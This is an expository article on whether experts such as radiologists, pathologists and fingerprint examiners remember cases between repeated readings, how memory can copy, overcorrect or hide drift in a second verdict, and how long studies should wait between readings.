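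Researchers invited radiologists from a network of 38 German university hospitals to try out an online reporting tool, without saying that it would test their memory. Each radiologist reported on ten chest films, filling in a form about signs such as fluid around the lungs. Every film came with an invented patient name, an age or date of birth and a short clinical history. At least 24 hours later, each radiologist saw 12 more films, six from patients in the first session and six from new patients, and said for each film whether they remembered the patient. If they did, they could also try to pick out the invented name and the film's position in the first session.

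Of the 82 radiologists who signed up, 76 finished both sessions, but the main analysis covers only the 33 whose answers the team could classify for all 12 films. Their median gap was 34.9 hours. They said they remembered 99 of the 198 returning patients, a hit rate of 50.0%, and 40 of the 198 new ones, a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. This gives

d′ = z(0.500) − z(0.202) = 0 − (−0.83) = 0.83,

R = (0.500 − 0.202) / (1 − 0.202) = 0.37, or 37%.

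The d′ is almost the same as for chest films in the experiment by Evans and colleagues (0.80), but the guess-corrected rate in that experiment was 50%. The German readers were more cautious about saying "old". If Evans's radiologists had been just as cautious, with the same d′ and a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate would have been about 49% and their guess-corrected rate about 36%. The guess-corrected rate is easier to understand than d′, but it depends on judges' threshold for saying "old" as well as on how much they remember.

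The familiarity rarely led to a correct name or position. Readers tried to give either one for only 23 of the 396 films, and they got at least one right for 5 films, or 1.3% of the total. They were right about the position in 3 of 19 attempts, while blind guessing among ten positions would be right in about 2. Fink and colleagues also calculate that if one of these radiologists went through 1,000 films containing a single patient she knew, she would have a 50% chance of recognising that patient and would wrongly "remember" about 202 others.

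The 1.3% comes from asking radiologists for an invented name and a position in a list, which they had no reason to learn. The team didn't ask what they had reported, so the figure shouldn't be read as the chance that a judge remembers her earlier verdict. A radiologist could easily forget that a patient was fourth in the list and still remember that his lungs were full of fluid.

The 50% hit rate doesn't carry over directly to a blinded repeat either, because the readers never saw the same film twice. They saw follow-up X-rays of returning patients, who might have been standing differently or have got better or worse in the meantime. A judge in a retest sees the identical image and would probably recognise it more often. Fink and colleagues call their design a worst case, which is fair as far as the short gap and the high share of repeats go, but using follow-up films made recognition harder.

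The main result is also in some doubt because it leaves out 43 of the 76 readers who finished. Fink and colleagues suspect that the 33 they included were more attentive or more motivated than the rest, which would make the hit rate too high. The other 43 said "remember" less often, for 25% of films compared with 35%, but without a full classification nobody can tell how many of those answers were right.

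At the German rates, a judge who reads 25 new films will feel she remembers about 5 of them, and one who reads 25 repeats will feel she remembers 12 or 13. So in a retest with no new cases, like the one for fingerprints, even weak recognition might make a judge suspicious.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners do no better. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) showed 16 qualified examiners and 40 students 50 prints for five seconds each, gave them word puzzles for five minutes and then tested their memory. As in the German study, the "old" items were not the original images but different impressions of the same fingers. The examiners were right 54.2% of the time and the students 52.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Examiners said they had seen 33% of the old fingers and 25% of the new ones, a d′ of about 0.25.

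The same examiners did much better over a few seconds. When they saw two prints separated by a blank screen for five seconds, they correctly judged whether both came from the same finger 67.9% of the time, against 53.5% for students. Corbett, Tangen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, gave 44 examiners 30 seconds to study a print like those from crime scenes. Half a second after it disappeared, the examiners had to find the same finger among ten inked prints. They succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 41% for untrained people of the same age and education and 10% expected from guessing.

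So examiners can remember a print long enough to compare it with another, but they seem to forget it soon afterwards. Thompson and Tangen suggest that they may never develop a lasting memory for prints because they normally work with both prints side by side. This makes it rather unlikely that many examiners in the seven-month retest by Ulery and colleagues recognised the pairs. It is still possible, since those examiners saw the identical images again and had probably studied them for much longer than five seconds.

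### Why striking cases are the exception

Recognition varies widely from one image to the next, which these averages don't show. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, radiologists were better at recognising films with more incidental abnormalities, or more striking ones. They remembered a lump that might be cancer better than a slightly curved spine.

Psychologists explain this by distinctiveness. If someone reads a list of 30 animals that also contains the word "bread", she will probably remember "bread" best because it is unlike everything else on the list. What counts as distinctive therefore depends on the rest of the set. In half of Ryan's films, the central line had ended up in the wrong vein. Radiologists don't see this often, and it would catch their eye in the clinic, but it didn't help them remember films in the experiment because so many showed it.

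How distinctive a case is also depends on who is looking. In a small 1985 experiment described by Haygood and Evans, Hillard and his colleagues showed 15 radiologists 20 chest films for half a second each and tested them immediately on 40. The most senior radiologists correctly classified 71% of the abnormal films as old or new, but only 48% of the normal ones. First-year trainees did better on normal films (67%) than on abnormal ones (55%). Hillard's explanation was that radiologists gradually build up a mental picture of what a normal chest looks like and how much it can vary, so normal films stop standing out.

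Schill, Wolfe and Brady (2021), in *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness*, tested the idea more carefully on 32 radiologists at a conference and 53 people without medical training. Participants saw a series of single-breast mammograms for three seconds each, with some repeated either 3 or 30 images later. After each one, they rated how abnormal it looked and how sure they were that they had seen it before. The images showed 40 normal breasts, 40 with a visible cancer and 40 that looked healthy but came from women with cancer in the other breast.

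Schill and colleagues used the ratings to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen repeat gets a higher "seen before" rating than a randomly chosen new image. Guessing would give 0.5. Radiologists scored 0.85 for images that returned after 3 others and 0.75 for those that returned after 30, compared with 0.70 and 0.64 for the untrained group. Schill and colleagues avoided d′ because it assumes that familiarity varies equally among old and new images. In their data, as in most recognition tests, familiarity varied more among the old ones. A judge's d′ can then change when she moves her threshold, even if her memory is the same, so small differences in d′ between studies are weak evidence of a difference in memory.

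At the longer interval, radiologists remembered mammograms with a visible cancer better than normal ones, by about 0.05 on this scale. The untrained group, if anything, remembered the normal ones slightly better, probably because the normal breasts happened to look less alike. So the cancer images were easier to remember only for people who knew what the white patch meant. Schill and colleagues suggest that a radiologist may remember the abnormality and its position instead of the whole image.

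Earlier research had found that radiologists can sometimes sense from a half-second glance at a healthy-looking breast that the woman has cancer in the other one. Schill and colleagues tested whether this vague impression also makes an image more memorable, and found no evidence that it does. Their radiologists didn't rate images of the breast opposite a cancer as more abnormal than normal images, so they may not have had the impression at all.

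Experts don't always remember abnormal images better than normal ones. In Evans's earlier experiment, cytologists did (d′ of 0.99 against 0.34), but mammogram specialists remembered both equally well (0.89 and 0.88). The title of a 2012 article by Pitman, Kok and colleagues, *Cancer on a mammogram is not memorable*, continues "readers remember their recalls and not cancers". A recall means asking a woman to come back for more tests. The title suggests that readers remember a suspicious patch that turns out to be harmless, but not a cancer they overlooked. That would fit Schill and colleagues' findings, since a lesion that nobody notices can't make an image distinctive. Judges would also be more likely to recognise cases they called positive than cases they cleared, so a retest could overstate how consistent their positive verdicts are.

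Haygood has experienced both extremes in her own work. Her hospital's dictation system used to leave a film in the queue for about a second after she had finished reporting on it. Several times, she reopened the same film, usually an essentially normal chest X-ray, and dictated a second report without noticing. An administrator would then ring to ask which report she wanted to keep. But she immediately recognised a forearm X-ray from four years earlier, and remembered the patient's name and the type of tumour. It was a cancer that had spread from the kidney, and it had needed so much blood that the channel carrying the artery into the bone had visibly widened.

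## Whether memory changes the second verdict

A judge can recognise a case and still judge it afresh. Haygood and Evans point out that recognising an image matters to a study only if it affects how the reader interprets the image. So researchers also need to know how often the first reading changes a judge's second verdict, and how much this distorts the results.

### How memory gets into a verdict

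The simplest way is copying, where the judge recognises the case, remembers her answer and gives it again. Haygood's hunt for the third nodule is an example, though she did a bit more than copy. Her second report was probably more complete than a fresh one would have been. She also admits that she may only have thought there were three nodules the first time. If so, her memory led her to look for a nodule that wasn't there.

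Copying the verdict she remembers raises a judge's agreement with herself, while overcorrecting by talking herself out of it lowers that agreement.

In a false memory, the judge mistakes the film for another and gives the other film's verdict. Her answer then matches her real first verdict only as often as two unrelated answers would match. In the invented example of the radiologist who calls 20 films in 100 positive, that is 68% of the time. If she is otherwise 90% consistent and confuses 5 films in 100, her agreement drops to about 89%. False memories also occur with new cases. The German radiologists "remembered" a fifth of the patients they had never seen.

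Implicit memory probably has much the same effect as copying the first verdict, but the judge doesn't notice it. In a study by Kallergi, two PET/CT readers were sure they remembered nothing, yet their readings two days apart were much more alike than their readings a month apart.

### A simple model of copying

Let a be the probability that a judge with no memory of a case would give the same verdict again. Let m be the probability that memory makes her repeat the verdict, whatever she would otherwise have said. She agrees with herself whenever memory makes her, and on the remaining cases she agrees with probability a. The agreement that a study observes is therefore

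A = m + (1 − m)a.

If a is 0.90 and m is 0.20,

A = 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.92.

Copying a fifth of the verdicts adds only two points because most of the copying makes no difference. Out of 100 repeats she copies 20 verdicts, and she would have given 18 of them again anyway. Another way to write the formula is

1 − A = (1 − m)(1 − a),

which means that memory removes a share m of the disagreements. Here it removes 2 out of 10.

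The table gives the observed agreement for other values. The last row is about drift.

| | m = 0.10 | m = 0.20 | m = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True agreement 95% | 95.5% | 96% | 97.5% |
| True agreement 90% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| True agreement 70% | 73% | 76% | 85% |
| True agreement 50% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| True shift of 10 points | 9 points | 8 points | 5 points |

If judges repeat a remembered verdict equally often on all cases, agreement between the first and second verdicts rises by one percentage point on easy cases and by ten on cases where the judge is equally likely to decide either way. Memory therefore makes judges look more consistent than they are mostly on borderline cases, which are usually the ones a retest is meant to examine.

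To see how copying hides drift, suppose the radiologist calls 20 films out of 100 positive in January. In March a new guideline makes her readier to suspect tuberculosis, and she would now call 30 of the same films positive. If she copies a fifth of her January verdicts, the expected number in April is

(0.20 × 20) + (0.80 × 30) = 28.

The study observes a shift of 8 points instead of 10. In general, if p1 and p2 are the shares of cases she would call positive at the two readings without memory, the observed shift is

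m × p1 + (1 − m) × p2 − p1 = (1 − m)(p2 − p1).

Copying earlier verdicts also hides shifts in a judge's verdicts, which is a more serious problem than inflated agreement. If a judge is highly consistent, copying can't raise her agreement by much, because there are few disagreements to remove. But it hides the same fraction of a shift however consistent she is. Memory can therefore mislead a researcher who uses repeats to check for drift, even when it barely changes the agreement figures.

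Adding more cases reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct the measured shift. If judges copy their remembered verdicts on 20% of repeats (m = 0.20), 100 repeats contain only 80 fresh readings, so the researcher needs 125 repeats to get 100 fresh readings. She will still measure a true shift of 10 points as 8. To recover the true shift, she has to divide the measured shift by (1 − m), which requires knowing m.

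To consciously copy her first verdict, a judge has to recognise the case, recall the verdict and follow it. The German radiologists had a guess-corrected recognition rate of 37% after about a day and a half. If they also recalled their verdicts on half of the cases they recognised, and always followed them, m would be about 0.18. But nobody has measured how often judges recall their verdicts on cases they recognise, and implicit memory could influence a second verdict without any of these steps.

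### What copying does to a comparison of two conditions

The same formula applies when researchers compare two ways of reading the same cases. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers on film and 90% on a screen, and m is 0.20. If she starts with film, her screen result falls to 88%. If she starts with the screen, her film result rises to 82%. A study that counterbalances the order gets averages of 81% for film and 89% for the screen, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. The gap would also be 8 points if everyone started with film.

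Counterbalancing does not correct for pure copying. It helps when memory improves the second reading, as it did for Haygood. Suppose that seeing the film before adds five points to whichever reading comes second. If everyone starts with film, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. With a counterbalanced order, the gap stays at 10.

Haygood and Evans advise that a counterbalanced study can do without a time gap, which is sound if researchers are worried that memory will favour one condition. But if readers copy their first verdicts, leaving no gap will still make the two conditions look more alike than they are, and researchers may conclude that they don't differ.

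Many published studies don't include enough information to judge whether memory changed the second verdict. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found 68 in which memory could affect the results. In 15 of these, the researchers showed at least one condition at the same point in the viewing order to every reader. Reports of 36 of the 68 left out at least one of three facts: how the researchers ordered the conditions, how they ordered the images, and whether they left a gap between viewings.

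### Where the model breaks

The model assumes that memory can only pull the second verdict towards the first. If judges sometimes overcorrect, this is wrong, and a little overcorrection can hide a lot of copying. Let r be the probability that a judge rejects a verdict because she remembers giving it. With only two possible verdicts, overcorrecting always produces a disagreement, so

A = m + (1 − m − r)a.

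With a at 0.90 and m at 0.20, an r of 0.022 brings the observed agreement back to 0.90. About two overcorrections in 100 cases cancel out 20 copies, because the judge would have agreed with herself on 18 of the 20 anyway, while nearly every overcorrection turns an agreement into a disagreement. Observed agreement may therefore look unaffected by memory even when memory affected more than a fifth of the judge's verdicts.

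Overcorrection can also produce apparent drift when a judge's standards haven't changed. If the radiologist who called 20 films positive and 80 clear overcorrects on a tenth of each group, two positives become clear and eight clear films become positive. She now calls 26 films positive, and the study records a shift of six percentage points.

The model also uses the same m for every case, although experienced radiologists remember abnormal films better than normal ones. If a radiologist copies mostly her earlier positive verdicts, a drift towards calling fewer films positive will be harder to see than a drift towards calling more.

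### Do judges repeat their verdicts on cases they recognise?

If judges often consciously copy their first verdicts, they should be more consistent on the cases they recognise than on the ones they don't. Researchers have tested this twice on chest films and found little sign of such a difference.

One test used the repeated films from the central-line experiment by Ryan and colleagues. Haygood and Evans report that the radiologists were slightly less consistent about the line's position on films they recognised than on films they didn't, though this difference could easily be chance.

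The other test used the experiment in which 13 radiologists looked for nodules and rated how sure they were that they had seen each film before. The researchers analysed the results in six ways, and in five they found no significant link between recognising a film and reading it consistently. In the sixth, they left out films rated only "possibly" seen or "possibly" not seen, and the radiologists were slightly more consistent on the films they recognised (P = 0.04). This is weak evidence, since there is a fair chance of getting one such result in six tests by luck.

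But it's also where you would most expect an effect. Radiologists who aren't sure whether they have seen a film often guess, and by the guess correction, about four in ten of the repeats that these readers called familiar were lucky guesses (about a quarter for the central-line films). Mixing these guesses with real recognition shrinks any difference between the two groups.

Both studies were also small. Suppose a radiologist would agree with herself 90% of the time without memory, recognises half of the repeats, and copies her earlier verdict on half of those. She will then agree with herself on 95% of the recognised films and 90% of the others. The central-line experiment had 480 repeat readings (24 radiologists with 20 films each), which gives it little more than an even chance of detecting a five-point difference. The nodule experiment had 260, which gives it about a one-in-three chance.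 An 80% chance would require about 860 repeat readings (43 radiologists with 20 repeats each), and more because readings by the same person are not independent.

The studies are more informative if the task was harder. At a true agreement of 70%, the same amount of copying would produce a 15-point difference, which the central-line experiment would almost certainly have detected and the nodule experiment probably would have. So these results are evidence against heavy copying on hard films, but provide little evidence about moderate copying on easy ones.

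Adding more readers wouldn't solve another problem, which is that recognition isn't random. In the central-line experiment, the films that radiologists recognised tended to show more abnormalities, or more serious ones. If those abnormalities also make it harder to see where the line ends, radiologists would be less consistent on those films, and this could cancel out the effect of copying their earlier verdicts.

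Radiologists may also remember a film without remembering what they were asked about it. Someone who recognises a patient by the mass in his lung may not remember his central line. In Haygood's case, the nodules she had to report were also what made the film familiar.

Judges may be most likely to copy their first verdict when the feature that makes a film familiar is also the one they have to report, but nobody has tested this. Haygood and Evans conclude from the mixed results that it is still unclear whether memory changes the second verdict.

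### Trying the model on fingerprints

The fingerprint retest allows a rough estimate of m. On whether a latent was good enough to identify somebody, examiners agreed with themselves 92.2% of the time after days and 89.7% after months. If they had forgotten everything after seven months, then a is 0.897 and A is 0.922. Solving the model for m gives

m = (A − a) / (1 − a) = (0.922 − 0.897) / (1 − 0.897) = 0.24.

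When Ulery and colleagues count three possible answers instead of two, the figures are 88.8% and 84.6%, and m is 0.27. So the examiners might have copied about a quarter of their verdicts in the first week or so, but there are several reasons not to believe this.

With 900 quick repeats and 1,403 slow ones, sampling error alone means m could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.4.

Drift could also explain much of the gap. At the later reading, examiners were slightly more likely to call a latent good enough. They moved 85 latents into that category and 59 out of it, a net shift of 26. If drift caused all 26 extra changes, ordinary inconsistency accounts for only 118 of the 144 changes, which lowers the rate of change from 10.3% to 8.4% and m to 0.07.

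The two sets of latents also differ, because the team drew the later ones mostly at random but not the quick repeats. Nearly all the changed verdicts were on prints that examiners had disagreed on, and verdicts on those prints changed about 17% of the time. If such prints made up 47% of the quick repeats and 62% of the later ones, that difference would produce the whole gap without any effect of memory.

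However, if examiners still remembered some latents after seven months, the true a is lower than 0.897 and m is higher than 0.24. A better estimate would require randomly assigning examiners to see the same latents again after either a week or seven months.

### How to check a study for memory

The researcher can check whether the judge recognises a case by asking, "Have you seen this before?" The question should come after the verdict is final, because asking earlier invites the judge to search her memory for the old answer. The researcher should also ask about new cases, because the judge will find some of those familiar too.

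The first question about recognition tells the judge that some cases may be repeats, and she reads the rest knowing this. In the nodule experiment by Haygood and colleagues, forewarning made no significant difference to how many films the radiologists recognised, but a judge who suspects a repeat might still try harder to be consistent. Saving all the questions for the end doesn't work well either, because the researcher has to show the films again, and by then the judge has seen every one of them that day.

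Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, avoided the problem by testing memory in a separate group of doctors. In their main study, 286 intensive-care doctors in China judged 12 chest films for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and judged them again two months after a training course. For the memory test, the team emailed the same 12 films to 24 other doctors without explaining why. Two months later, the team sent these doctors the same films mixed with 12 new ones and asked which they had reviewed before.

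These 24 doctors were right about 55.2% of the old films and 48.6% of the new ones. They therefore said they had seen 51.4% of the new films before, which makes d′ about 0.1 and the guess-corrected rate about 8%. On this evidence they had forgotten nearly everything. But the doctors in the main study had spent at least an hour and a half on the course, where they discussed all 12 films until they reached a consensus. The 24 doctors took no such course, so they probably had much less to remember. A separate group is a fair check on the judges' memory only if its members do everything the judges do.

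Asking judges to recall their earlier verdict is of limited use, because a judge who has just given her second verdict may assume she gave the same one before. If she copied her first verdict, this assumption is correct, so the researcher can't tell a real memory from a guess.

Reading times and confidence ratings don't depend on what the judge thinks she remembers, so they might reveal implicit memory. If judges read repeats faster than new cases, or feel surer about them, the first reading has left some trace. The comparison has to be within the same session, because faster reading in a second session could just be practice. Haygood and Evans describe an analysis by Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues, who found in four studies that readers spent less and less time on each case as a session went on.

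The repeats and new cases must also be equally difficult. The researcher can arrange this by making each film a repeat for half of the judges and new for the other half. If judges then spend an average of 52 seconds on a film they have read before and 60 seconds on the same film when it is new, the earlier reading is the likely reason. This doesn't prove that the verdicts changed, since judges may find their way around a familiar film more quickly. Equal times don't rule out an effect of memory either, because the time saved by copying an earlier verdict could cancel out the extra time that overcorrecting probably takes.

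### Why not drop the recognised cases?

If the judge says she recognised 26 films out of 100, the other 74 are not representative of the full set, so calculating agreement on them alone is a problem.

Suppose 40 of the 100 repeats show a striking lesion, on which she agrees with herself 95% of the time, and 60 are plain films, on which she agrees 80% of the time. Her overall agreement is 86%. She recognises half of the striking films and a tenth of the plain ones, but judges every film afresh, so memory does no harm at all. Deleting the 26 recognised films leaves 20 striking films and 54 plain ones, and her agreement falls to

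(20 × 0.95 + 54 × 0.80) / 74 = 84%.

The researcher tried to remove an error that wasn't there and introduced one of two points. If the striking films had been harder to judge, the error would have gone the other way. The error also varies between judges, because people with better memories have more of their striking films excluded, so two equally consistent judges could end up with different scores.

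The probe can make this worse. A judge who has just found a nodule may feel that the film is familiar if she also found it last time, but not if she missed it then. The films she calls familiar will then include too many on which she agreed with herself, and deleting them makes her look less consistent than she is. It's better to keep all the cases in the main result and report the recognised and unrecognised ones separately. If the two figures are close, readers can see that it hardly matters whether the recognised cases are kept.

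### Judges who have learned the right answer

If the judge learns the correct answer between the readings, she may copy it rather than repeat her first verdict. Her accuracy then goes up, and her agreement with herself goes down on the cases she first got wrong, though her own judgement may be no better.

The doctors in China are an example. They got 42.0% of the films right before the course and 55.3% after it. If the course taught them nothing except the answers to those 12 films, the model gives

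m = (0.553 − 0.420) / (1 − 0.420) = 0.23.

Remembering fewer than a quarter of the answers would have been enough to produce the doctors' whole improvement. They may well have learned something more general, but nobody can tell, because Peng and colleagues used the same films both times. It seems clear that few doctors remembered all the answers, since 80 of the 286 got fewer films right after the course than before.

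Knowing the answer may even change what a judge sees. Psychologists call this visual hindsight bias. In one experiment, people watched a blurred photograph of a celebrity's face slowly become clear. Afterwards, they overestimated how blurred the face had been when they recognised it.

Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, looked for something similar in 34 radiologists (the number in the methods section; the abstract gives 40). Every mammogram showed either a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium), and each had five versions, from clear to 45% visual noise. The radiologists saw each image for three seconds and rated how sure they were that it showed one or the other. In some blocks of trials they saw the clear versions first and the noisiest last, and in others the order was reversed.

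On the noisiest images, the radiologists scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear versions and 0.55 if they hadn't. The score is the probability that a radiologist rates a random calcification as more like a calcification than a random mass, so 0.5 is guessing. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.005). Averaged over all five noise levels, seeing the clear version first made no significant difference, so it seems to matter mostly when the image itself contains little information.

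Schill and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' perception had improved. They shuffled the six mammograms in each block and chose breasts with similar outlines, so that a radiologist couldn't easily work out the answer by recognising an image. But they don't report asking whether anyone recognised an image, and some radiologists may have done so and remembered "mass" from a minute earlier, which would make the result ordinary copying. The experiment also covered minutes instead of months, and the radiologists had to say which abnormality they saw, not whether there was one.

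Warning people about hindsight bias may not help. In the experiment with celebrities' faces, a warning made no difference. Another team suggested that a warning might reduce the bias in radiologists looking for lung nodules, but Schill and colleagues note that warned radiologists may just be overcorrecting to give the answers they think the researchers want, which would also distort a retest.

It is safer to keep the correct answers from the judges until after the second reading, as the fingerprint team did. This is harder with cases from a judge's own work. A radiologist who sends a patient for a biopsy will often hear the result, and she is more likely to hear it for patients she called positive than for those she cleared. If a researcher later uses those films as repeats, she may know the answers for her positive verdicts but not for her negative ones.

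## How long to wait between readings

A radiologist who has forgotten a film can't repeat her first reading from memory, so most researchers wait before retesting, but they disagree on how long. American guidelines for pathologists recommend at least two weeks, federal guidance for software makers recommends at least four, and the breast biopsy team waited nine months.

### Why forgetting slows down

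Haygood and Evans, relying on a 1986 paper by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, write that most forgetting happens within a month and that the loss then levels off. They say memories fade because new memories interfere with old ones, memories compete with each other, and recalling one thing can make related things harder to retrieve.

The curve flattens partly because weak memories fade first. Suppose, generously, that a radiologist could recognise all 100 films right after reading them. Eighty are plain, and every week she forgets half of the plain ones she still remembers. Twenty are striking, and she takes a year to forget half of them. The table shows how many films she would still recognise.

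| | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain films (80) | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Striking films (20) | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| All films (100) | 39 | 24 | 12 |

The judge forgets striking films and ordinary films at different steady rates, so the total she recognises drops steeply and then flattens. She forgets 15 films between two and four weeks, but only 12 more over the next eight months. Of the 24 films she still recognises at four weeks, 19 are striking ones, so waiting longer helps less and less.

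Forgetting can take much longer than a month to level off. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a psychology course and found that their memory of it declined for about three years before it stabilised. The students had spent far longer on that material than anyone spends on an X-ray. An hour spent on a difficult case falls somewhere between that and a glance at an X-ray.

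If interference causes much of the forgetting, the number of similar cases a judge sees during the gap should matter as well as the number of weeks. A radiologist who reads 140 chest films a week reads 560 in four weeks. A pathologist who sees seven breast biopsies a week sees 28 in that time, and would need about a year and a half to reach 560. Nobody has shown that equal numbers of cases produce equal forgetting, but it seems unlikely that both would forget the same amount in four weeks.

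### What researchers do

In their review of radiology experiments, Haygood and colleagues also recorded the gap between readings. The gaps in the 68 experiments that memory could have affected were as follows.

| Gap between readings | Experiments |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 1 to 13 days | 18 |
| 14 to 27 days | 9 |
| 28 to 48 days | 12 |
| 60 days or more | 7 |
| Not stated | 16 |

The median gap was 14 days and the most common was 7. One team waited 730 days, which raises the average to 37. Where a report gave a range, the reviewers used the lower end, so some of the real gaps were a little longer. Even so, 24 of the 52 teams that reported a gap waited less than two weeks or not at all.

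Many of the short gaps were probably chosen for convenience. Researchers sometimes recruit radiologists at scientific meetings, and Haygood and Evans point out that these readers usually have to finish everything within a week.

Other researchers wait much longer than the guidelines recommend. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026) tested whether neuroradiologists miss more brain haemorrhages in a brightly lit room. Four neuroradiologists read 42 head scans under bright light, then read the same scans in normal dim light more than six months later. The team chose this gap because radiologists in the central-line experiment by Ryan and colleagues recognised some of the films they had seen before. But those radiologists came back after one to three days, so the experiment supports waiting longer than three days without showing that six months is necessary.

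Joyce and colleagues also relied on the gap alone, because all four readers started in the bright room. The readers made four errors in 168 readings under bright light and two in dim light. Anything they still remembered after six months, or had learned in the meantime, would have favoured the dim room.

### What the guidelines recommend

In 2013 the College of American Pathologists, a professional body, published guidelines for laboratories that want to diagnose from scanned slides instead of using a microscope. The laboratory's pathologists should first diagnose at least 60 cases both ways, with at least two weeks between the two viewings. A panel later reviewed the newer evidence and kept the two weeks, as Evans, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, explain. (This is Andrew Evans, a pathologist, and not the Karla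 Evans of the memory experiments.)

The panel found 14 studies that reported both the gap between readings and how often pathologists gave the same diagnosis on glass and on screen. Five used a gap of one to four weeks, and nine waited more than eight weeks. Agreement averaged 93.2% after the shorter gaps and 93.3% after the longer ones. If memory had been inflating agreement after short gaps, you would expect it to be higher there, so the panel saw no reason to lengthen the two-week wait.

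This is weak evidence because the comparison is between different pathologists reading different slides. Agreement varied a lot across all 33 studies the panel reviewed, with the middle half between 91% and 97%. With that much variation, comparing five studies with nine leaves an uncertainty of roughly five points either way. Under the copying model, pathologists would have to copy about 70% of their earlier diagnoses to raise agreement from 93% to 98%, so the comparison could miss any realistic amount of copying. The panel gives no figure for gaps shorter than two weeks, so these studies can't show that two weeks is better than two days.

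The panel says nobody had designed a study to find the best washout period for this purpose. It still rates its two-week recommendation as strong and the evidence as moderate.

Even a small amount of copying could matter, because the panel tells laboratories to investigate if agreement falls below 95%. If a laboratory's true agreement is 94% and its pathologists copy a fifth of their diagnoses, the measured agreement is 95.2%, so the laboratory would not investigate.

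When the College asked for public comments, 90% of the 111 people who responded on this point accepted the two-week gap, some of them with changes. Some wanted at least four weeks, and others wanted no gap. One argument against a gap was that scanners occasionally miss a piece of tissue, and a pathologist who has just seen the glass slide is more likely to notice what is missing. The panel suggests that a technician could compare each scan with its slide instead.

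The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a longer gap in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for companies that sell software for marking possible abnormalities on medical images. To test such software, companies often have radiologists read the same images with and without it. If the readers do this in separate sessions, the FDA recommends leaving "at least four weeks to avoid memory bias" and says longer gaps "may be advisable". It says companies that choose a shorter or longer gap should provide data to support it. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as final in July 2026.

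The FDA cites no study to support the four-week gap. It asks for data on longer gaps, which is a bit odd because the same paragraph says they may be advisable. This request makes four weeks the easy choice for a company, since that gap needs no justification.

### Testing the gap directly

Campbell and colleagues compared intervals of two and four weeks in *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015). Three pathologists diagnosed slides and later diagnosed a set of 120, half of which they had seen before, saying for each slide whether they remembered it. They remembered 40% of the old slides after two weeks (26, 22 and 24 of 60) and 31% after four weeks.

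These are raw hit rates, so they include lucky guesses. If the pathologists also "remembered" a fifth of the new slides, as the German radiologists did with new patients, the guess-corrected rates would be

(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 25% after two weeks, and

(0.31 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 14% after four.

Doubling the gap would have removed slightly less than half of the real recognition. If every further doubling did the same, real recognition would fall to about 8% after eight weeks and 2% after nine months. The Chinese intensive-care doctors, who had a guess-corrected rate of 8% after two months, fit this curve closely, though perhaps by coincidence. With only three pathologists, the drop from 40% to 31% could itself be chance, and the false-alarm rate comes from another profession.

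The College's panel knew of this experiment and accepted that so much recall could influence a study. It kept the two-week gap because it saw no effect of the gap's length in the 14 agreement studies.

Kallergi's study of PET/CT readers, which hinted at implicit memory, began by accident. According to Haygood and Evans, she wanted to know whether a high-resolution scan of the head and neck helps doctors who already have a whole-body PET/CT of a patient with thyroid cancer. Two readers interpreted the whole-body scans. Kallergi had planned a gap before they read the same patients with the extra scans added, but they finished the second reading within two days, while she was out of town.

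She told them she suspected memory would affect the results. They protested that they hadn't remembered the scans, but she persuaded them to wait a month and read the combined scans again. The first two readings were similar, and the third differed significantly from both.

The second and third readings used the same scans, while the first used fewer. If the readers had started afresh each time, the second reading should have been closer to the third than to the first. It was closer to the first, which is hard to explain unless the first reading had some influence.

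Memory isn't the only possible explanation, though. The readers' standards may have shifted during the month. They also knew by then that Kallergi suspected them of repeating themselves, which gave them a reason to try to give different answers. The experiment suggests that two days was too short, but without a fourth reading we can't tell whether a month was long enough.

### What the residents' null result means

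Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, in *Do physicians remember cases?*, ran a controlled test with a much longer gap. In their study, 48 trainee pathologists diagnosed digital images of breast biopsies. Between 9 and 39 months later, each diagnosed ten images, five repeats and five new. Some trainees' repeats were new cases for others, so a difference between repeats and new cases couldn't simply be due to one set being easier.

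To look for effects of the first reading, the team checked whether residents were faster on repeats, were more confident about them, or found them easier. It found no significant difference in any of the three, even among residents who had waited only 9 to 14 months.

How reassuring this is depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. If a resident takes two minutes over a biopsy on average, with a standard deviation of one minute from case to case, then a study with 48 residents reading five images of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting a general speed-up of about 15 seconds.

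The study would probably have missed a rare effect. If the residents remembered one repeat in ten and needed half the usual time for it, they would save a minute on those cases but only six seconds on the average repeat. The study would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Yet if they copied their old diagnosis every time they remembered a case, m in the copying model would be 0.10, which is enough to turn a true agreement of 70% into 73%. The analysis of the 9 to 14 month group is even less sensitive because the group is smaller. A confidence interval for the difference in time would be more useful than the non-significant result because it would show how large an effect is still compatible with the data.

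Brunyé and colleagues' results support the view that nine months is enough, which is reassuring for the breast biopsy retest (Elmore worked on both studies). They conclude that the results support a washout of at least nine months, but they tested no shorter gap, so they can't show that anyone needs to wait that long, and four weeks might have given the same null result.

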